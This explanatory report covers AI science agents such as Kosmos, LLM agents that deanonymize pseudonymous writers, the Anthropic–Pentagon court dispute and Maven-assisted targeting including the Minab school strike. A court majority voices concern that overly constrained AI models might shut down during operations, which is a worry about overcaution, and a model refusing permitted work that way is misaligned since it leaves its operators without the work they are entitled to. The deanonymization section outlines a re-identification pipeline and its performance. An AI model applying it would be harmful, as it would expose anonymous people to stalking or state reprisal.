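The paper presents seven discoveries, three of which repeat results people had already reached. In one of these, researchers had switched on nerve cells that lower a mouse's body temperature. The resulting state, similar to hibernation, protected the brain from injury, but only if the researchers let the mice cool. The researchers measured substances in the brains of 17 mice to find out why. They had not yet published their answer when Kosmos received the same measurements.

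Kosmos found that the largest change was in nucleotides, which cells use to build DNA and carry energy. The raw materials had decreased and the finished nucleotides had increased, as they would if cells were recycling old parts. The reading agents found papers that describe this recycling as a way to save energy in the cold. Kosmos also tested whether the cells were making nucleotides from scratch and concluded that they were not.

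The researchers had also picked out nucleotides and suggested recycling. Nine of the 15 substances that Kosmos ranked highest were among their top 15, and the sizes of the changes matched almost perfectly. The match in sizes is weak evidence, because both calculated averages from the same numbers. Picking the same explanation out of many possible ones is more impressive. Still, the agreement shows only that Kosmos reasoned as the researchers did, and both could be wrong. The data recorded how much of each substance was present at one moment, which cannot show how fast cells were making it, so Kosmos was too confident in ruling out production from scratch.

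### A finding that was new

Another dataset recorded gene activity in the brains of mice aged 6 to 28 months. Kosmos had to explain why ageing harms neurons in the entorhinal cortex, where Alzheimer's disease often starts, more than similar neurons elsewhere. It found a gene, *Atp10a*, that was more active in the vulnerable neurons but became less active with age. A literature search showed that the gene makes a flippase, an enzyme that moves certain fats to the inner side of a cell's membrane.

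Kosmos then checked whether other flippases made up for the loss, and found that nine had declined too. When one of these fats stays on the outside, it acts as an "eat-me" signal to microglia, the brain's immune cells. Kosmos therefore proposed that ageing neurons in this region display the signal and microglia consume them. As this hypothesis predicts, genes that microglia use to consume other cells had become more active.

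The researchers who created the dataset had missed this idea, though they could follow every step once they saw it. To check the claim, Edison had its own data-analysis agent test it five times on the same data. All five runs supported it. Five runs on mouse data from another research group also supported it, though the changes there were smaller. On data from people with Alzheimer's, four of five runs supported it.

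The new datasets are evidence that flippase genes become less active. The repeated runs add less evidence than the same number of independent tests would, because copies of one agent are likely to make the same mistakes, and each was told the answer it was supposed to test. None of these checks measured whether the fat reaches the outside of the neurons or whether microglia eat those neurons, which would require looking at cells.

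### What the citations help people check

Because of its citations, a report takes much less work to check than to produce. Each discovery draws on eight or nine agent tasks. At two hours a task, a scientist could repeat the work behind three or four discoveries in about 50 to 70 hours, compared with 707 hours for the whole run. A reader who doubts a number can open the notebook and read the code that produced it.

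But a report can match its code exactly and still be wrong. In *OpenScientist*, Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026) ran an open-source rival to Kosmos ten times on data from 325 people in an Alzheimer's study. The system at first read empty cells as zeros, so it counted people who had no brain scan result as free of amyloid, the disease's characteristic protein. It also treated duplicate records as different people. After the researchers corrected the data and instructions, the final run agreed with an independent human analysis about which blood test worked best. The study, which shares several co-authors with the Kosmos paper, criticises closed systems for preventing independent verification.

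Citations also leave out work the report does not use. Three or four discoveries cite at most about 36 of the roughly 200 tasks in a run. If the other tasks included many failed attempts to find a pattern, a cited result is more likely to be a false finding that comes from testing many ideas. The research assistant in *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) keeps a hash-chained notebook, in which each entry contains a code calculated from the previous entry, so anyone can detect a later change. A complete notebook of this kind would let a reader count the failed attempts.

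### A test by outsiders

*When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) tests three of Kosmos's claims about radiation and cancer. It compares the genes Kosmos chose with thousands of genes, or sets of genes, picked at random. If random choices do just as well, the claim has no special support.

Kosmos claimed that the activity of five DNA-repair genes predicts how strongly cells respond to radiation. In four types of cell, 76% of random five-gene sets had at least as strong a relation to the response, and the relation for Kosmos's set was in the wrong direction. Nusrat and Nusrat call the claim false, though "unsupported" would be fairer. Kosmos should not have drawn any conclusion from four cell types, because they can be ranked in only 24 ways, so even a perfect relation in either direction would occur by chance one time in twelve.

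A claim about a gene called *CDO1* did much better. The gene's activity had a correlation of 0.70 with part of the radiation response in 16 types of breast cancer cell, and only 0.39% of random genes matched that. However, 0.39% of 20,000 genes is 78 genes, and the test used the data in which Kosmos had found *CDO1*, so a test on new cells would be stricter.

The third claim was that 12 genes predict whether prostate cancer returns after treatment. When two patients were compared, a score based on these genes correctly predicted whose cancer would return first about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This was better than 98% of random gene sets, but 37% of random sets did as well on another measure, the difference in risk between patients with high and low scores. Nusrat and Nusrat classed the result as uncertain.

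All these results concern the 2025 design. *How We Built Kosmos* (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, 2026) calls it "Legacy Kosmos" and describes a successor that writes its own tools and discusses the work with scientists as it goes. The successor may well be more accurate, but wider tests in 2026 still found problems. *K-Dense BYOK* reports an earlier trial of nine leading models on requests from real scientists, in which no model's work was good enough, in the view of all three judges, for a specialist to accept with minor edits. The judges were AI models, so this is only rough evidence.

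### Laboratory results from rival systems

Google's Co-Scientist produces hypotheses and uses agents to debate and rank them, but people run the experiments. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of laboratory tests of some of its suggestions on cells or small lab-grown pieces of liver tissue.

| Suggestions tested | Worked |
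|---|---|
| Leukaemia drugs that experts chose from its top 30 | 3 of 5 |
| Leukaemia drugs it proposed without expert input or earlier laboratory evidence | 1 of 3 |
| Targets for treating liver scarring | 2 of 3 |

Six successes in eleven is a good result for new ideas, but specialists picked the candidates, so they deserve part of the credit. To measure Co-Scientist's contribution, a laboratory would also have to test drugs that specialists chose without it.

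A drug that succeeds in a dish can also work well on only some cancer cells. KIRA6, the one drug that worked in the second row, halved the growth of one line of leukaemia cells at a concentration of 10 nanomolar and that of non-cancerous cells at 180 nanomolar. Halving the growth of two other leukaemia lines took 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose high enough to treat those cancers might do more harm to healthy cells. Binimetinib, one of the drugs in the first row, had already shown limited benefit in a trial on patients whose leukaemia had returned. Co-Scientist suggested trying it on newly diagnosed patients instead.

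Co-Scientist did badly at a task closer to Kosmos's. In *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026), experts reviewed papers that several systems had written about wearable-sensor data, without knowing which system had written each one. They rejected Co-Scientist's work in 11 of 13 reviews. The paper's own system did best, with 3 rejections in 21 reviews. Co-Scientist is built to propose hypotheses rather than analyse data, so the comparison is weak evidence about the quality of its drug suggestions.

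*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes the path from hypothesis to experiment and back as "still often anecdotal". A computer can often check a candidate solution in mathematics immediately, but a biological test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. A laboratory that ran Kosmos every day would receive about a hundred proposed discoveries a month, far more than it could test.

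Robots can do some of the testing. Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, describes a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that proposes experiments on yeast, runs them in a robot laboratory and interprets the results. But *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that a robot can repeat a systematic error with great precision, and that laboratories with the same faulty software can all reproduce the same false result. It also reports tests of published scientific statements, which found good evidence that 43 were repeatable, but only 22 were reproducible or robust when conditions varied. A system that reads 1,500 papers will read unreliable ones too. The best protection is for another laboratory to repeat the experiment with different equipment.

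## Identifying anonymous people from their scattered online writing

Swanson connected facts about fish oil in one set of papers with facts about Raynaud's in another. The same kind of search can connect two sets of writing by one person, such as a career profile under a real name and years of comments under a pseudonym. Each comment may reveal little, but the details from all of them combined may fit only one person.

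### How few facts single someone out

Latanya Sweeney, a privacy researcher, showed that the combination of zip code, date of birth and gender is unique for 87% of the US population. Roughly 30,000 zip codes, 29,000 possible birth dates over eighty years and two genders make about 1.7 billion combinations, for a population of a few hundred million. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four points in place and time could single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched supposedly anonymous film ratings from Netflix to public profiles on the film site IMDb, using only a handful of films.

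These methods need data in tables, where a computer can compare one entry with another. Ordinary comments aren't organised this way, so linking them to a person took a skilled investigator, who would do it only for an important target. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen et al., 2026) tested whether language models can do this work. The models summarise what a person's writing reveals, search for similar profiles, compare the closest candidates, and give a name only when they are confident enough. The researchers did not release their agent, code or data, to avoid helping anyone unmask real people.

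### Precision and recall

The researchers needed people whose identities they already knew so that they could check the answers. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and an agent with web search then tried to work out who each person was. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest.

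*Recall* is the share of people who could be found whom the system correctly identifies, here 226 out of 338, or 67%. *Precision* is the share of its answers that are right, here 226 out of 251, or 90%. A system that answers only at very high confidence usually has higher precision and lower recall. Each search cost $1 to $4, which comes to about $1.50 to $6 per correct name.

The researchers also tested the reverse case, starting from a person's name to find their hidden account. They tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to their owners' accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. For comparison, they adapted Narayanan and Shmatikov's method to facts such as employers and cities.

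| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search for similar summaries | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| The same search, then a language model compares the candidates | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Most of the gain at 99% precision came from comparing the candidates. The 45.1% is less certain than it looks, because another analysis in the same paper gives 33.0% for the same precision and number of accounts. The older method was also at a disadvantage, because it could work only after the researchers reduced each person's writing to a list of 332 possible attributes.

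### Much weaker results on film forums

A fairer comparison used Reddit. The researchers took 9,781 people who had written in its largest film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones, and treated each person's writing in the two places as if it came from separate accounts. Both methods received the films each person had discussed, with estimated ratings and dates, but only the language model could also read the reviews. At 99% precision, the new method matched 2.8% of people and the older one matched none.

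Nearly half of these people had discussed only one film in both places, and the new method matched 1.2% of them. It matched 17.0% of those who had discussed ten or more films. How easily people can be identified therefore depends heavily on how much they have written and how distinctive it is.

Lermen and colleagues admit that their tests probably overstate recall. People who link their accounts to their real names may not care about anonymity, and may reveal more than someone who is hiding. Two halves of one Reddit account also resemble each other more than a person's main account resembles a secret one. Some of the posts may also have been in the models' training data.

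One test did involve people who were meant to be anonymous. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about how they use AI. Lermen and colleagues tested their agent on 33 that discussed past research, and judged that it had identified nine people correctly and two wrongly. They had to check the matches by hand and could not fully verify them. Scientists who describe their published work are also easier to identify than most people.

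### Searching for people who are not there

Everyone in the LinkedIn test had a Hacker News account to find. In practice, a searcher often doesn't know whether the person has one, and this can greatly reduce precision. If only one person in a hundred had an account, at most about one search in a hundred could produce a correct match, even if the system made no more wrong guesses per search than it did in the test.

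| | Everyone has an account | One in a hundred has an account |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| People with an account | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct matches | 45,100 | 451 |
| Wrong matches | 456 | 456 |
| Precision | 99% | about 50% |

The system still recognises people as well as before, but there are far fewer correct matches for it to find and just as many chances to guess wrong. It could make even more wrong guesses than this, because the right account is no longer there to match better than a wrong one.

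Lermen and colleagues give a general formula:

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here *π* is the share of people searched for who are in the data, and *T* is the recall. *M* is how often the system names the wrong person when the right person is in the data, and *F* is how often it names anyone when the right person isn't in the data. In the example, *π* is 1%, *T* is 45.1%, and *M* and *F* are both 0.456%.

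They applied the formula to Reddit histories that they had split by date, and got a result much more favorable to the searcher. They report that even if only one person in 10,000 has a match, the system finds at least 9% of those people at 90% precision. In a million searches, 100 people would have a match and the system would find nine of them. To keep 90% precision, it could make only one wrong match in all those searches.

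But the researchers ran only 5,000 searches for people who had no match. Even if the system made no false matches in them, the true rate of false matches could still be as high as about 0.06%, by the same reasoning as for the 299 successful plans. At that rate, a million searches would produce 600 wrong matches and a precision of about 1.5%, and the experiment is too small to distinguish that from a precision of 90%.

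A precision of one half is still very useful to an investigator, who would have 907 names to check instead of 100,000. It would be terrible for a government to act on the list unchecked, since about half of the people it questioned or arrested would not have written the comments. Checking may be hard, because a person who denies owning an account usually can't prove that it isn't theirs.

### When a lower cost becomes a new power

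Lermen and colleagues say that their models use the same clues a skilled investigator would recognise, so the change is in how much work identification takes. Most of these identifications were previously out of reach because they took too much work. The researchers estimate that the agent does in minutes what could take a person hours, though they did not time any investigators on the same profiles.

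If an investigator needs four hours for each account, a million accounts would take 2,000 investigators a full year. At $1 to $4 per account, an agent would cost $1 million to $4 million. A rich state could afford either, but to use investigators it would have to recruit 2,000 people and trust them all to keep the work secret. Some might refuse to unmask a journalist, or might tell a journalist about the work.

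At that rate, a police force with only 100 investigators could search for 50,000 people a year, so it would have to choose whom to search for. A judge or a reporter could then ask why it chose a particular person. A force that could search for everyone would need no prior suspicion, and could identify people first and look for reasons to suspect them afterward. At that point, the fall in cost probably amounts to a new power. That power also covers old comments, because people cannot reliably withdraw what they wrote when being identified seemed unlikely.

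The lower cost also helps private individuals, including stalkers, fraudsters and journalists who investigate officials. But a state can do more with a name, because it can arrest the person and may hold tax, travel or police records to add to what it found. Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites limit bulk access to users' posts and that AI companies watch for misuse. They are pessimistic about the companies' ability to detect it, because summarising, searching and ranking all look like ordinary work.

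### Anthropic and the Pentagon

What a state may do with such tools was part of a public dispute in 2026 between Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms for the department ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree.

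Anthropic's chief executive refused, arguing in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that some mass surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble this "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a full picture of anyone's life. Lermen and colleagues' results support the claim that AI makes assembling such data cheap. One of the paper's six authors works at Anthropic, but ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, directed the research.

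The Pentagon replied that it would never conduct mass domestic surveillance because the practice is already unlawful, according to Zeale's *Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic technology*. It also objected to giving a supplier a say in its operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had wanted the department to call it in real time for permission to make an exception. AFPI, a think tank that filed a brief for the government, argued that a company embedded in military systems should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

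If all mass surveillance were illegal, Anthropic's restriction would add nothing to a contract that permits only "all lawful uses". But the two sides evidently meant different things by "mass surveillance", since Amodei's main example was the lawful purchase of data. The Pentagon's objection about control still has merit, because someone has to decide where ordinary intelligence work ends and mass surveillance begins, and voters cannot remove a company's executives. The restriction was also a weak safeguard, because it existed only in the contract and Anthropic could neither see what the department asked Claude nor block a forbidden use. Hegseth said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns.

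### Two laws and two rulings

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and in March his department formally applied that label under two laws. Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the company won an initial ruling in California on 26 March, but that on 8 April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the label during the case.

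The final rulings also went opposite ways. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the California court struck down the designation under the older law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. She found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it, and that the government conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. In her view, the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising it in public.

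On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. The court relied on a 2018 law with a broader definition. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority read the law as covering manipulation by anyone, whatever their motive, and thought Anthropic's training of each new version qualified. The majority also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law requires deception or subversion and does not cover a supplier that openly enforces its restrictions.

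Anthropic cited the difficulty of predicting what a language model will do as a reason to keep Claude away from certain tasks, while the majority cited it as a reason for the Pentagon to avoid a supplier it did not trust. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

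### Combining data that are each lawful to hold

Neither court ruled on whether the government may buy scattered data about Americans and have an AI system combine them. Older US Supreme Court decisions give some support to the idea that a collection can be more private than its parts. In 1989 the Court let the FBI withhold a man's criminal record from journalists, although the entries came from public records in various places. The justices saw a great difference between records found by searching many courthouses and a summary on one computer. But the decision limited what the government had to release and did not restrict what it could compile for itself.

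In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police had used a court order to make phone companies hand over 127 days of a suspect's location records. The Supreme Court held that they generally needed a warrant, partly because such tracking is far cheaper and easier than following someone. The ruling did not settle what happens when a company willingly sells similar records to an agency, or when people have published the information themselves.

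The government can argue that it should be free to read anything that is publicly visible or that advertisers can buy. An officer who reads one suspect's public comments is doing ordinary police work, and it is hard to say how many comments or people the officer could search before it stopped being ordinary. Lawmakers could avoid that question by regulating identification instead of the data, and require a warrant before an agency uses AI to identify the person behind an anonymous account. A judge deciding whether to grant the warrant would need to know the system's precision for the people the agency was searching for, which could be far below the 99% from a test in which everyone had an account.

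## Military targeting with AI and the Minab school strike

The US military's Maven Smart System combines scattered intelligence to propose targets for attack, much as an agent unmasks an anonymous writer by combining details from years of comments. The system grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017. Google worked on the programme at first but withdrew in 2018 after protests, and the software company Palantir took its place.

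### From sensor data to a list of targets

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes two main parts of Maven. Computer-vision models, trained on vast amounts of aerial images and video, detect objects such as vehicles. The Smart System then shows these detections on one screen with data from drones, satellites, radar and text reports. An informant's report of a weapons store, a satellite picture of a building and a video of lorries parked outside it might each mean little, but together they may make the building a target. Analysts can do this work without Maven, but more slowly, so most of what it produces was out of reach only because of the time the work would have taken.

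Maven can also find things that people overlook. During the 2019 raid that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, it detected a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha that the military's observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men in the vehicle and severed the arm of a third, named Barakat. Barakat said that he and his two friends were going home from work at an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim. If his account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was in treating it as a target.

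### Minutes per target

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credits Maven with helping the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The averages below use 1,440 minutes per day. The last row assumes 20 reviewers who each work 12 hours a day.

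| | First 24 hours | Average over 38 days |
|---|---|---|
| Targets struck per day | 1,000 | 342 |
| Minutes between targets | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| Minutes of review per target, with 20 reviewers | 14 | 42 |

With 200 reviewers, each target would get ten times as much review time, but reviewers would spend some of that time on proposals they rejected.

People can start checking buildings before the war begins. At an hour per site, 25 people could check 1,000 buildings in a 40-hour week, so the limit for fixed targets is mostly staffing. Time is a hard limit for moving targets, because a mobile missile launcher may drive away within the hour. Vision of Humanity (2026) describes Maven as designed to compress decisions that once took days into seconds, which would leave people no time to check either kind of target.

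### The strike on the school

On the first day, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The air strikes began at 9.45 in the morning, and Amnesty International (2026) cites the provincial governor's statement that the school was hit an hour later. The building had once stood inside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that satellite images analysed by Amnesty show that a wall appeared between the school and the compound between 2013 and 2016, at least nine years before the strike.

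Counts of the dead vary. In March the International Commission of Jurists (2026) reported at least 175, while Livingstone reported at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor put the toll at 156, including 120 schoolchildren, and that a UN fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children. Airwars (2026), which records civilian harm in war, counts at least 157 dead and at least 95 wounded. The last three death counts are close, though they may rest on some of the same records.

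The missiles probably hit the building that the attackers had chosen. Human Rights Watch (2026) found evidence of accurate guided weapons rather than stray ones. According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, the UN mission also rejected the idea that the school was hit by accident during an attack on the base, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Even if the attackers meant to hit the building, they may not have known it was a school.

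AFP's *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026) reported in March that President Trump had blamed Iran. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, conceded that the strike "correlated" with an American missile. By late September, the US military had not officially accepted responsibility.

### Maven's part in the mistake

Bloomberg's investigation of September 2026 drew on people involved in an internal Pentagon review. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), these people said that military records still listed the school as an IRGC facility, and Maven recommended it among the sites for the first day. Some staff at Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts took minutes.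 Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

The outdated record is the best-supported of these causes. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Central Command's preliminary assessment also found that US intelligence maps did not show the conversion to a school, and that the site had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. The evidence for overconfidence and the effect of staff cuts comes from unnamed sources. The Pentagon had not published its review by 23 October.

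Officials and outsiders disagree about how much the software is to blame. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and spoke of "human error in wartime". David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed AI had helped with the targeting but that a person had made the final decision. He gave this as his own assessment, not as a finding of the review. It is consistent with Bloomberg's account, in which Maven informed a human decision but did not order the attack. It would be more useful to know what that person looked at before deciding, and for how long.

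People might have made the same mistake without Maven, since they would have started from the same record. But someone who spends hours on a target list has more chances to check a recent photograph, and a faster system can lead to more strikes based on a database's old errors before anyone corrects them. Nothing about the school was beyond human understanding, and Amnesty found the wall in satellite images, though it already knew which building to examine.

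### Experiments on automation bias

If Bloomberg's sources are right about overconfidence, Minab is a case of automation bias, which psychologists had measured before Maven existed. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation, and gave some of the students an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it and the researchers had told them the gauges were always reliable.

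If 20 of 1,000 proposed targets were wrong and reviewers accepted 65% of them, 13 would get through. Trained officers deciding whom to kill may well be more careful than students in a simulation. But they would see 49 good recommendations for every bad one, and people learn to stop checking after long runs of good advice.

In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a study closer to military work, asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust its advice. Those who knew slightly more were the most likely to rely on it too heavily, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public, so this is only indirect evidence about officers, but it suggests that a short introduction to AI could be worse than none. Maven gained about 50,000 users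 between January and September 2026, doubling its total.

### Using AI to check the intelligence

Central Command responded to the strike partly by expanding Maven's role. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg, reports dozens of changes. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts determine whether a building is military or civilian. The military also uses more open sources and has tightened the procedures for updating planned targets before a strike.

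Whether this restores a check depends on how many errors the software catches and how reviewers react to it. Suppose again that 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, and that reviewers working alone would catch half, so 10 get through. If the new software catches 80% of the errors, only 4 get through even if the reviewers stop looking. If it catches 40% and they stop looking, 12 get through, which is worse than with reviewers alone. The danger is greatest for sites that the software does not flag, because reviewers may take the lack of a warning to mean there is no problem, as the students in the flight simulation did. Central Command could measure the effect by putting known schools and clinics on practice lists and counting how many get through review.

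A program that consulted only the military's own database would have wrongly confirmed that the school was an IRGC facility, while one that searched local maps or recent satellite images could have raised a doubt. Maven still cannot correct the official databases itself, so the same error can return in the next list unless a person fixes the entry.

### Somalia before and after Maven

A single strike such as Minab cannot show whether AI makes targeting better or worse overall. Shabibi's study, which Airwars published with the news site The Intercept in November 2026, compares the two years before the military introduced Maven in Somalia in December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

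| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Nearly two thirds of the increase came from the larger number of strikes, and the rest from more deaths per strike. With so few strikes, the rise from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5 could easily be due to chance.

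Maven may have contributed to the increase in strikes, since its purpose is to find more targets faster. But the Trump administration had loosened the rules shortly before. It declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", dropped the requirement of near certainty that civilians would not be harmed, and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Either Maven or the new rules could explain the whole increase. To separate their effects, a researcher would need data from a place where the rules were loosened but Maven was not used, or a list of the strikes that used Maven.

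The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, although it can. A spokesperson told Airwars that an internal investigation had found no sign of AI in the targeting for a strike on 2 February 2024 that killed a civilian. Without such information for most strikes, the study cannot show that Maven caused deaths. Its finding of no evidence that Maven reduced harm has the same weakness, because the looser rules could have masked a real reduction.

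### The case that AI makes strikes more accurate

Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce civilian casualties, told Air & Space Forces Magazine in *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that AI could help militaries improve their record, provided that people remain accountable. The argument is plausible because a program can compare every proposed target with every known school and hospital, which a tired analyst may not do, and such a comparison might have saved the children at Minab.

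According to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which Bot Mutiny cites, the first models detected objects correctly less than 30% of the time in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. These figures are several years old and do not necessarily apply to Somalia, whose drone footage the developers had used for training. Lawfare's review of the book credits later versions with helping to defend Ukraine.

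Deaths can rise even when AI makes strikes more accurate. If AI cut the harm per strike by a third but tripled the number of strikes, the total harm would double. Steven Feldstein, a former US official at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. The systems do not assess whether all the strikes bring victory, and he thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with success. Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and ships in the Strait of Hormuz.

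### What US policy requires of people

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot, and what counts as appropriate can vary with the weapon and the situation.

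It also governs weapons, whereas Maven is software that helps people choose targets but does not fire at them. Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select targets independently and human commanders decide on every strike. Negotiators at the United Nations have been discussing a treaty on autonomous weapons, but Bot Mutiny reports that their definition covers only systems that both select a target and strike it. For the same reason, the ban on lethal autonomous warfare that Anthropic wanted in its Pentagon contract would not have covered a strike that a person approved.

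A person who glances at a screen and presses a button satisfies a rule that a human must decide. In The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’*, Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, says she also wants commanders to have access to the intelligence behind a strike so that they can question the target themselves. For a building, that could start with the date of the newest evidence that it is still in military use. A reviewer who saw that the school's entry was at least nine years out of date would have had a reason to look for a newer picture.

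## The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. In November 2026 this allowed mathematicians to accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in their subject, within a day, although nobody had read it through. By contrast, no program can establish from military records alone that a building is still a base, because the records can be out of date.

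### What the hypothesis says

A prime number, such as 2, 3, 5 or 7, has no factors except one and itself. The next prime is hard to predict, but primes are fairly regular on average. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these proportions gives an estimate, li(x), of the number of primes up to x. Up to a million, the estimate is 78,628 and the true count is 78,498.

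The Riemann hypothesis limits how far the two can drift apart, as Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. It implies that, for every x from 2,657 upwards,

|true count − li(x)| < √x · ln x / 8π

For a million, the right-hand side is about 550, and the actual gap is 130.

Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …, which *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes as encoding the primes. The function is also defined where this sum has no finite value, including at some complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly ½. Each of those zeros adds a ripple to the count of primes, and a zero with a larger real part would add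 a larger ripple.

Computers had checked more than 12 trillion of these zeros without finding an exception, but checking cases could not prove the hypothesis, and such evidence can mislead. The estimate li(x) is too high for every x anyone has tested, yet J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is too low infinitely often. The smallest known case is near a number with 317 digits.

### A proof without a paper

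On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note saying that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs, with no accompanying paper. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Alpöge's attempts to get readable text from Claude had produced more than 250,000 pages. The code also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

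*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge thought of combining two techniques that worked in a simpler setting, and found a comparable setting for the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him. One step uses theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

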